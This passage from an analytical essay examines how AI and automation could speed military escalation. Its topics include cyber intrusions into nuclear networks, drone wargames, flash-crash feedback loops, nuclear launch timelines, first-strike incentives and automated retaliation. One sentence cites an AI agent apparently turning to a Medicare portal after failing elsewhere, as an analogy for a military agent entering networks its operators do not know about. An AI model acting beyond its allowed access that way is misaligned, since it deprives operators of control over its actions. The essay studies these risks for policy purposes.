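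The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky have since modeled these ideas mathematically. Their 2023 paper, *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguishes mistrust (uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities) from misperception (an imperfect view of its actions). In the 2025 version, public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict. Roughly, rivals can recover from an error more easily when both see the same misleading event, because each can understand why the other reacted.

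In the patrol-boat case, only B knows about the first shot for eleven minutes. If B fires back in the fifth minute, A's commanders will see an unprovoked attack, and the exercise will already have made them think an attack was more likely. An agreed accident notice might help, but A cannot send one until it notices the first shot.

### Intrusions into shared nuclear and conventional networks

A cyber intrusion can be even harder to interpret than a gunshot, especially if the network serves both nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls this overlap entanglement. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) says that American nuclear command increasingly relies on satellites and communication links that also support conventional forces, and that Russian and Chinese systems probably do too. All three militaries are developing plans to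 attack such systems in a conventional war.

If state A disables a communications relay to stop state B from aiming conventional missiles at A's ships, A may also cut off B's orders to its nuclear forces. B cannot tell from the damage what A intended, just as it could not if A had bombed a radar that also feeds a nuclear warning network.

*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes several ways a state could misread an intrusion. Spies and saboteurs may enter a network through the same flaw, and analysts need time to work out what a piece of malware can do. Even if they conclude that it only copies data, someone could use the flaw for an attack until the defenders find and close it. Malware can also spread by accident from a conventional network into a nuclear one, and a third party may have written it. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq,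 it found that someone had hacked its military networks. Officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

A state may suspect a cyberattack when there has been none. An old component could fail during a crisis, and the operators might blame a cyberattack, particularly if their superiors would otherwise blame them. A sophisticated attack may leave no visible trace, so a government that finds nothing wrong cannot be sure that it is safe.

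The danger exists even when a state does not fear losing all its nuclear weapons. Acton (2018) uses the term "misinterpreted warning" for cases in which a state mistakes a conventional operation for preparations to use nuclear weapons. For instance, Washington might conclude that an intrusion into its early-warning system was a Russian attempt to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear strike. US policy in 2018 explicitly kept open the option of responding with nuclear weapons to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems.

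Just as OpenAI's agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing elsewhere, a military AI agent ordered to search a supply network could enter a nuclear one without its operators knowing. Their government would then deny an intrusion that the rival state could see on its own screens.

So far, states have rarely responded to cyber operations with force. During President Trump's first term, the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, judged that such operations had not escalated conflicts, because governments treated them as a form of espionage and political pressure. It also warned that a more aggressive American policy could change this. People directed most of these operations, but militaries are now giving more of the work to software. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* quotes the White House cyber strategy of March 2026, which promises to use AI agents for "network defense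 and disruption".

People in rival nuclear states have waited out false alarms of nuclear attack. An article on War on the Rocks, a security policy website, attributes this restraint to the caution that nuclear weapons induce, and suggests that officials would probably be less careful about responding to a cyber operation with conventional force. That seems plausible, but no great power has yet had to interpret an intrusion into its nuclear networks during a war with another great power.

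### What states do after losing a drone

The best evidence for restraint comes from uncrewed aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) put 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four randomly assigned teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 and all four people on board had died.

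All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended a military strike, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would produce this split only once in 35 times. Two of the teams that lost a crew also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Players who lost a drone joked about it, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried about looking weak, and proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force.

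Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than of a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers saved the pilot. Officers therefore seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious even if nobody dies.

Real incidents fit this pattern fairly well. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

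On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk drone that cost about $130 million. The World (2022) notes that tensions were already high, but argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the drone had no crew. Trump said a person on board would have made "a big, big difference", and the United States responded with a cyberattack. But Trump also said he had stopped an airstrike ten minutes before it was due, after hearing that it might kill 150 people.

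On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it, and the drone was lost. Washington protested, published the drone's video and kept flying. In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024) points out that the pilot's manoeuvres would have violated a US-Russian agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. He thinks uncrewed systems can relieve pressure in a crisis because rivals can destroy them without killing anyone.

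But states may also confront each other more often when they have less to lose. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023) warns that armed drones may make it politically easier to use force. In a talk summarised in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg predicts more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. The overall effect depends on how often incidents occur and how likely each one is to escalate. If incidents with drones were half as likely to escalate but three times as common, the expected number of escalations would rise by half.

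The wargames have other limits. All the players worked from an American perspective, no opposing team could respond to their moves, and civilian leaders might choose differently. The players also did not have to decide whether the attack was an accident.

### When the machine does the killing

In these cases a rival destroyed a machine, but in the patrol-boat case a machine kills people, so restraint after losing a drone does not directly show how B would respond. B has four dead, the same number as the crew of the MC-12 in the games, and every team that lost that crew wanted to strike. One Air Force officer who took part said, "If they shot down our service members, we retaliate."

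Unlike those teams, B could retaliate for the deaths without killing anyone, by sinking the empty vessel that fired. The drone results suggest that A would be unlikely to go to war over this. But sinking the vessel would destroy evidence, and the option would not work if the vessel had already escaped or if A mistook the response for a wider attack.

There is some precedent for restraint after an unauthorised killing. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot. President Kennedy did not retaliate, although he said he would attack the missile sites if they fired on more aircraft.

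Iran's reaction was less typical when the United States shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Its leaders insisted that the attack was deliberate, but they did not escalate. Some historians think this belief helped persuade them to accept a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later, because they feared that the United States was entering the war. A nuclear-armed great power would have less reason to back down.

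No published experiment appears to have tested how the public or officials in one state react when a rival blames AI for a deadly accident. Research on civilian accidents gives only a rough idea. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reviews studies in which people blamed autonomous systems more than systems that relied on human input, and cites evidence that people overreact to crashes by self-driving cars. In the patrol-boat case, people could blame the software and spare A's leaders, or they could blame the leaders for sending out an armed machine they could not control.

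Surveys on military AI mostly measure public support for using it. *Algorithmic Aversion?* tests how attitudes to autonomous weapons change with the risk of accidents and with doubts about who is responsible. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* includes respondents from several countries because earlier experiments had concentrated on Americans. But someone who accepts the risk of mistakes by their own forces may be much less forgiving of a foreign machine that kills their country's sailors.

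For officials, the closest exercises are probably those run by RAND, an American research organisation. Participants play the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Other researchers have simulated accidents in wargames played by language models, but those measure how models behave. A more direct test would give officers the patrol-boat scenario with four deaths in every version. It would vary only whether a crew or a machine fired and whether the owner called the shooting an accident after five minutes, after a day or not at all.

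## How automated systems can escalate faster than people can respond

In the patrol-boat case, governments have to interpret a single shot. If both navies used software that returned fire automatically, several more shots could follow before anyone had interpreted the first, even if the rest of the software worked perfectly. CNAS warns that properly functioning systems could speed up combat so much that small mistakes grow into catastrophes before people can step in. This kind of runaway escalation has happened in a stock market, but no one has yet observed it in battle.

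### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices were already more than 4 per cent below the previous day's close when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. They recovered almost as quickly. Two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* contains their findings, and a blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints the summary.

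The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It had set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

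High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. These firms rarely hold many contracts for long, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000. Their trading raised the total volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell about 3 per cent in those four minutes. With few other buyers left, the fast traders began selling to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

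The fund's program followed its owner's instructions. It used trading volume to measure demand, a poor measure while computers were passing the same contracts back and forth. The fast traders' computers were limiting their firms' losses, as usual.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in the next three minutes, according to CME Group, the exchange's owner. The halt seems to have worked by interrupting the computers' reactions to each other, since the fund's program, the original cause, kept selling until about 2:51.

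Pauses were less helpful in the market for individual shares. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, and when these took effect at about 2:45, many buyers disappeared. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only some of their shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. A few shares sold for one cent and others for $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

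Regulators then introduced trading halts for individual shares. Market-wide halts also exist, and an exchange's filing with the SEC describes them as coordinated across shares and share options. An exchange can impose a halt because every trade on it passes through its computers and every trader has accepted its rules. In war, no authority controls both sides' weapons, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

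The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes a treaty requiring all military AI to pause or scale back attacks when some measure of escalation, such as the number of combatants, rises too quickly. The article accepts that an aggressor might gain by staying just below the threshold. Each side would also have to trust that the other's weapons would comply.

### A simple feedback model

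Suppose two states respond to each other in turn, and the size of each response is the size of the other side's last action multiplied by a fixed factor, *a* for State A and *b* for State B. If A begins with an action of size 1, B responds with one of size *b*, and A's next action has size *ab*. After *n* such rounds, A's action has size (*ab*)ⁿ. The exchange therefore grows if *ab* is greater than 1 and fades if *ab* is less than 1.

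If both sides have the same factor, the first ten responses are:

| Response | Size if both factors are 1.2 | Size if both factors are 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 2.99 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 3.58 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 4.30 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 5.16 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 0.11 |

If two sides each make their response 20% larger than the action they are answering, neither looks reckless, but the tenth response is about six times the size of the original action. With responses 20% smaller each time, the tenth is about 11% of the original size.

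Restraint by one side may not be enough to prevent escalation, because the outcome depends on the combined effect of both sides' responses. Two booksellers on Amazon demonstrated this by accident in 2011 with a textbook on fly biology. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's program then set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.27, so both prices rose by about 27 per cent a day, even though one seller was always undercutting the other. The higher price reached $23,698,655.93 before somebody noticed, according to Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

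The time between responses determines whether people can intervene. A price rising 27 per cent a day takes about seven weeks to climb from $135 to $23.7 million. Weapons that responded every ten seconds would make 66 responses in the eleven minutes before State A's commanders learn of the first shot. If each response were 1.2 times the size of the action before it, the last would be about 168,000 times the size of the first action, more than any navy could deliver.

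The model produces that absurd figure because it leaves out the fact that real forces lose weapons and run out of ammunition, and that response factors change. A government might ignore jamming but respond massively to the loss of a ship. The model also assumes that each side sees the true size of the other's action and acts only in response to it, and it has no scale for comparing a cyberattack with a missile. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson on feedback loops that lead to military conflict. His fuller model of arms races included the cost of arms, which slows a buildup, and old grievances, which can lead a state to arm even against a passive rival.

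The model can still show what a human pause would do. If A's system must wait for an officer before it answers B's second response, the exchange stops at 1.73, because B's system has nothing new to answer. But the pause does not lower A's response factor, and an officer who approves whatever the software proposes will restart the exchange. The pause helps only if the officer uses it to find out that the first shot was a mistake, or to order a smaller response. Pausing is also riskier in reality than in the model, since a real opponent might keep attacking.

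### Automated cyber defence

Feedback of this kind could be fastest in computer networks, where no physical forces have to move and software can respond in milliseconds. Rodriguez, summarising an interview with Paul Scharre, says that cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed, while logistics slow down physical war. There appears to be no public record of two states' automated systems escalating against each other, so any account of the danger has to rely on a hypothetical case.

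Suppose an AI agent defending State A's naval network detects a computer in State B searching it for weaknesses. The agent blocks the traffic and uses its standing permission to disable the computer, which B was also using to track ships. B's agent classifies the loss as an attack and disables two of A's communications relays. A's agent has permission to respond to that too. Within a minute, both navies could lose some of their ability to monitor the sea, and officers on each side would know only that the other had attacked. If one of the relays also served nuclear forces, B's intrusion could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

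The best point to require human approval is probably between protecting one's own network and acting on someone else's. Software can block traffic or isolate an infected machine at full speed, since this gives B nothing to respond to. If A's agent needed an officer's approval to disable a computer in B, the exchange would stop at its first step. The drawback is that a real attacker could keep using that computer for a few more minutes. The White House's plan to use AI agents for both defence and disruption includes both kinds of action.

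### Uncrewed vessels near the patrol boat

At sea, two sensible rules could combine badly. Suppose State B has two armed uncrewed vessels near its patrol boat, and their software fires on any vessel that attacks a B crew. State A has several uncrewed vessels nearby, and their software fires on any vessel that attacks one of the group. If one of A's vessels shoots at the patrol boat by mistake, B's two vessels fire at it as programmed, and A's other vessels then fire at them, also as programmed. By the time A's commanders hear about the mistake, several vessels may have sunk, and crewed ships may have come under fire too.

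CNAS observes that leaders who use autonomous systems in a crisis limit their own options, because the systems will carry out actions specified in advance even if the leaders have since changed their minds. One remedy is to limit what a vessel may do without human approval. Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that countries have had automatic missile defences since at least the 1980s. Shooting down a missile normally harms nobody on the other side and so gives that side little reason to retaliate, although in 2003 Patriot crews killed airmen when their system mistook aircraft for missiles. Firing at the ship that launched the missile is far more likely to provoke retaliation.

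A navy could therefore leave missile defence automatic but require a person's approval before an uncrewed vessel fires on another vessel. In the patrol-boat case, this rule would prevent the first shot unless a person made the same mistake as the software. If B alone had the rule, the four sailors would still die, but the exchange would stop there. The rule's weakness is jamming, because a vessel that lost its radio link would have to hold fire or withdraw. Commanders might accept that during an exercise but probably not during a war.

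### How long leaders have to judge a reported missile attack

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, describes how the United States would respond to a warning of Russian missiles:

| Minutes after launch | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Satellites detect the hot exhaust of the rocket |
| 4 | Early-warning teams report how confident they are that the attack is real |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and connect any advisers they can reach |
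| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates; ground radars detect the missiles by minute 15 |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and the Pentagon transmits it |
| 20–27 | Crews check the order and fire land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

This leaves the president about seven minutes to decide, though estimates vary. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives two or three minutes at best, while NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, quotes a limit of twelve. AI Frontiers gives 15 to 30 minutes, but that includes the time to verify the attack.

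The deadline applies only if the president wants to fire land-based missiles before Russian warheads can destroy them. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, so a president who waits can still retaliate. The US Congressional Research Service (2024) reports the argument that options for a prompt launch are not dangerous in themselves because the president may wait for better information.

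Critics doubt that a president should have to decide within minutes. National Security Archive (2019) quotes a critique from the Carter administration, which accepted that a president could decide that quickly but added that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Acton proposes a formal option to order a delayed response, which he calls "decide under attack".

AI could give leaders more time by sorting warning data faster and more reliably, and Scharre sees a legitimate case for this use. States have little reason to let software shorten the decision itself, because a state facing incoming missiles gains almost nothing by responding sooner than it must.

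### Whether manoeuvring missiles shorten that time

A hypersonic boost-glide missile launches on a rocket, like a ballistic missile. Its warhead then glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course. According to AI Frontiers, such weapons leave fewer than ten minutes for a decision because they get much closer to their targets before sensors detect them.

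Technical studies give only partial support to the claim that hypersonic gliders leave less time to respond. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a glider based on an American test vehicle. Over intercontinental distances, air resistance slows the glider so much that it arrives later than a ballistic missile on a low, flat path, though it is modestly faster than one on the usual high arc. Satellites can detect the launch, and even older American satellites could detect the hot glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, which cover about three quarters of its maximum range. Tracy and Wright conclude that gliders are unlikely to reduce response time by much. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that gliders are no faster than ballistic warheads and that the United States would probably detect the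 launch but could not predict the flight path.

Ground radar is a bigger problem because the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying glider until it is within a few hundred kilometres. Sayler (2024) writes in *Hypersonic Weapons* that this late detection leaves leaders less time to weigh a response. She also cites US officials who consider existing satellites inadequate for tracking gliders, one of whom said hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than what the satellites normally track. A glider could be that dim and still be detectable, so the officials and the simulation may both be right.

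A glider fired from Russia or China at the American mainland would therefore probably allow at least ten minutes of total warning. But leaders could lose the radar confirmation they now expect between minutes 10 and 15. Tracy and Wright calculate that a glider starting at 6 kilometres a second slows to 3 kilometres a second after 6,000 kilometres. At that speed it would cover the last 400 kilometres in just over two minutes, so radar would confirm the attack too late to help. An officer facing a reported glider attack could not do what Petrov did in 1983 and treat the lack of confirmation from ground radar as a sign of a false alarm.

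Some attacks would give less warning. The Congressional Research Service says that China has reportedly tested a glider that a rocket first carries into orbit. Such a weapon could approach over the South Pole and avoid American sensors that watch the north. Breaking Defense (2021) points out that at regional distances US forces rely on cruise missiles and crewed aircraft, which are many times slower than hypersonic weapons. If US forces used hypersonic weapons instead, a Chinese base might have minutes of warning rather than hours. American bases in Asia have faced ballistic missiles for years, so gliders would reduce their warning time less.

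### Could machines start a war within minutes?

Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that a "flash war" would be far worse than a flash crash, because battlefields have no circuit breakers. Sceptics reply that people have predicted such wars for decades. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) jokes that war at machine speed is ten years away "and it always will be", and notes that computerised militaries have become more frustrated in long conflicts. The Iran war fits this view. According to AI Frontiers, one military analysis described the race between Iranian launch crews and American drones as a "90-second war", but the war went on for months.

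Physical distance also limits escalation. A warship at 30 knots covers about ten kilometres in eleven minutes, so machines could fight only with the forces already in range. But rival forces are often close together in a crisis, and cyberattacks do not depend on distance.

Ammunition sets another limit. Six vessels with four missiles each must stop after firing 24, whatever their response factor. But 24 missiles could be enough to sink a destroyer with 300 people on board, and leaders would face a much worse crisis than one that began with four deaths. Cyber tools do not run out in the same way, although a defender who fixes a flaw disables every tool that depended on it.

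The strongest reason for doubt is that leaders are unlikely to hand over political decisions to machines. AI Frontiers argues that neither elected nor authoritarian leaders would let a machine decide on nuclear war, and notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. A fight between drones becomes a war only if governments treat it as one, and they have usually shown restraint after losing drones. But they would have to decide how to treat it after the exchange, perhaps with many people dead and no agreement on who started it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law adds that commanders with only minutes to respond may rely entirely on the software's assessment, in which case human involvement might delay escalation without preventing it.

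With the forces in service in 2026, machines are unlikely to start and fight a whole great-power war within minutes. A short automated clash that leaves leaders on the edge of war is more plausible, because it would need only a few armed machines on each side with permission to return fire. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that large-scale machine combat might be several decades away. It may come sooner, given how quickly Ukraine adopted AI-guided Hornet drones. But the Hornets were striking targets in Russia, and there is almost no evidence of how two fleets of autonomous weapons would behave against each other.

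## Why AI can increase pressure to strike first or reduce human control

A short clash between machines would be much more dangerous if either government believed it had to use its nuclear weapons quickly or lose them. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this belief in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. His example is a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to.

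### A threshold for striking first

Suppose State B fears that State A is about to launch a nuclear attack. In arbitrary units, the harm to B is 0 if there is peace, 80 if B strikes first and 100 if A strikes first. Striking first would still do B great harm because some of A's weapons would survive and A would retaliate. If B puts the chance of an attack at *q*, the expected harm from waiting is 100*q*, so B does better to strike only if *q* is above 80 per cent. If B could destroy nearly all of A's weapons, the harm from striking first might be only 30, and the threshold would fall to 30 per cent. If B put the chance of an attack at 56 per cent, it would wait in the first case and strike in the second.

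The calculation assumes that B must choose at once between striking and waiting, that it cares only about its expected losses, and that it would lose as much by striking first whether or not A was about to attack. It also assumes that B can estimate the probability that A will attack. Real leaders have other options, such as sending more submarines to sea or calling the rival, and most would want far more than a favourable calculation before killing millions of people.

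A is making the same calculation about B. Schelling found that the two fears need not build on each other gradually. In his model, each side has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If each side's chance is below the other's threshold, each can see that the other has no reason to strike, and the fears do not grow. If A's chance is above B's threshold, B will strike, and A, knowing this, will strike too. Technology that lowers the thresholds might therefore have no visible effect for years and then a very sudden one.

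Fear builds up gradually when warning systems can err. A system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for a plane, and on a fixed budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A frightened government accepts weaker evidence of an attack, so it becomes more likely to launch in response to a false alarm. Its rival then has reason to accept weaker evidence too. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken launch is 2 per cent plus half of the rival's chance, so that both settle at 4 per cent. If each side adds nine tenths of the rival's chance instead, both settle at 20 per cent.

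Both sides would be safer if they agreed to require stronger evidence before striking, but neither could check how much evidence the other required. With AI, that requirement might be a single number in a program. Schelling suggested that a rich state might benefit from paying to improve its rival's warning system.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, listed three ways to undermine it: finding and destroying the weapons, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, and shooting down the missiles that survive.

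AI might help with all three, and it could lower both sides' thresholds for striking first at once. The state with the new technology would expect less retaliation, and so less harm to itself from striking first. Its rival would expect more harm from being struck first. If that harm rose from 100 to 160, the rival's threshold would fall from 80 to 50 per cent, even though the rival had built nothing new.

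Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and the submarines are quieter than much of the ocean around them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because they cannot hear each other. An AI system could search for them by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors that respond to steel hulls, satellite radar used to look for faint wakes, and underwater drones.

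Recent technical assessments mostly conclude that this would not be enough. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. It found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improved detection, and only modestly. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) expects the submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years because navies can use the same sensors to protect their own fleets. Changes in the ocean may also make submarines harder to detect. In the simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), changing temperature and salinity shortened the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied in the North Atlantic and western Pacific.

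Some experts disagree. An article from City St George's, a London university, predicts that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. Erickson (2026) told a US congressional commission in *Statement for the Record* that America's undersea advantage is eroding and that China is building layers of sensors inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. This is a serious problem for American attack submarines, which might have to fight there, but a much smaller one for missile submarines, which can fire from thousands of kilometres away.

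An attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same time. If five were at sea and it had a 90 per cent chance of locating each, independently of the others, its chance of locating all five would be 59 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each, it would fail to find at least one about 5 per cent of the time. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

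Still, submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic.

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting. The trucks are probably more exposed than submarines because radar works well on land and AI can search drone and satellite images quickly. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that both countries keep their trucks in known garrisons in peacetime and would disperse them only when alerted. Dispersal would protect the missiles, but in a crisis the other side could easily mistake it for preparation to fire them.

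### Missile defence and command networks

Missile defence is far from able to stop a large retaliation. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts the success rate of each at 55 per cent. If each interceptor were fired at a different warhead, they would stop about 24, a small part of what one submarine can carry.

Pimpale nevertheless thinks a disarming strike could become feasible by the mid-2030s for a country with a large lead in AI. AI would speed up weapons design and make weapons much cheaper, so that country could afford thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space. This might take only two to five years, too little time for the other side to respond. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a shorter version of the argument, says costs could fall tenfold.

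Some of Pimpale's assumptions about software already look cautious. Pimpale expects AI to handle tasks of several days in the early 2030s, but in November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. The assumption that factories and launch sites could keep pace is harder to defend. Pimpale accepts that the speed of physical experiments would eventually limit progress. A rival would also probably notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit, even if the country launching them described them as something else, and could respond fairly cheaply by keeping more submarines at sea.

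Outsiders know least about attacks on command networks, because a state that revealed such a weapon would help its rival repair the flaw. Wargames provide some evidence of how people might use one. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes games that other researchers ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many players who had a way into their opponent's nuclear command network used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such access went on to launch a nuclear attack.

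### When belief is enough

An attacker would need to be almost certain of destroying all of its rival's forces before attempting a disarming strike, but the rival might react out of fear if it merely doubted that its forces would survive. The technical assessments are therefore more reassuring about the risk of a deliberate strike than about the risk of a frightened reaction. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. A president probably would not, but China's leaders could not be sure of that.

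Boasts can have a similar effect. Asia Times reported a Chinese claim that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. The German broadcaster DW says the system's developers hope to link it to drones and surface ships in a network that scans the ocean in real time. This network is still only a goal, but a rival's planners might feel they had to assume the worst.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that reliable AI tracking could increase the incentive to strike first. Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, adds that even the perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising. Perceptions may be least accurate when a technology is new. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an early period of hype, when people overestimate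 how well a system works, and a later period when they trust it too little.

Uncertainty can also discourage an attack. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, expects AI to help those who hide weapons as well as those who look for them, for example by steering underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. An attacker that suspects half its targets are decoys has less reason to strike, though it may build more weapons so that it can hit them all.

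A government might even attack because of an advantage that its rival does not have yet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if states believe advanced AI will let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a motive to start a preventive war before a rival gets it. Unlike in Schelling's model, where B strikes because it expects an attack now, B could start a preventive war even if it were confident that no attack was coming this year.

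### Why a state might automate retaliation

A state that doubts its second strike can build more weapons or hide them better. It can also make retaliation less dependent on leaders who may be dead. The Soviet Union did this with Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand". Accounts of the system differ, and experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Most describe roughly these steps:

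| Step | Who or what carries it out |
| --- | --- |
| Switch the system on | People in the Soviet command |
| Look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory | Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors |
| Check whether the leadership can still communicate | Machine |
| If it cannot, transfer the authority to launch | Machine |
| Decide whether to launch | A lower-level officer in a protected bunker |
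| Broadcast the launch order to the missile forces | Rockets carrying radio transmitters |

Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority but left the decision to a person. The officer could in principle refuse. But someone sealed in a bunker, with sensors indicating nuclear explosions and no answer from Moscow, would have had little information on which to base a refusal. The Modern War Institute says Russia has reportedly kept the system.

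The Soviet Perimeter system gave leaders a reason to wait when a warning of attack was uncertain, because it would let the country retaliate even if they were killed. In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an AI-based equivalent for the United States because faster and stealthier weapons were leaving less time to respond. Better missile defences could tempt other states to build similar systems. North Korea said in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command, a strike would follow "automatically and immediately", though this may describe standing orders to officers rather than a computer system.

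Automation can also make a threat more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small territory is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling proposed threatening a risk of war instead. Somebody in a rowing boat cannot credibly say, "Row, or I'll drown us both", but can rock the boat until the other person rows. He also imagined a box that its owner could not switch off, containing a roulette wheel that might start a war on any given day. If the risk were 1 per cent a week, both sides would face a 41 per cent chance of disaster over a year.

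An automatic launch system resembles that box, because a program follows its instructions even when the result is suicidal. The system works as a threat only if the other side knows about it and believes it is on. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, so it probably wanted to guarantee retaliation more than to improve its bargaining position.

Most leaders have a strong reason to avoid such a machine because they want to be able to change their minds. In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Russia has gone furthest towards removing people from the weapon itself. It has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years, though how close it is to deployment is disputed.

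### Testing automated threats on British MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether an automated threat would work better than an ordinary one. Participants in their experiments read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO did so. In one version, people would still decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically as soon as Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Participants who read this version were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

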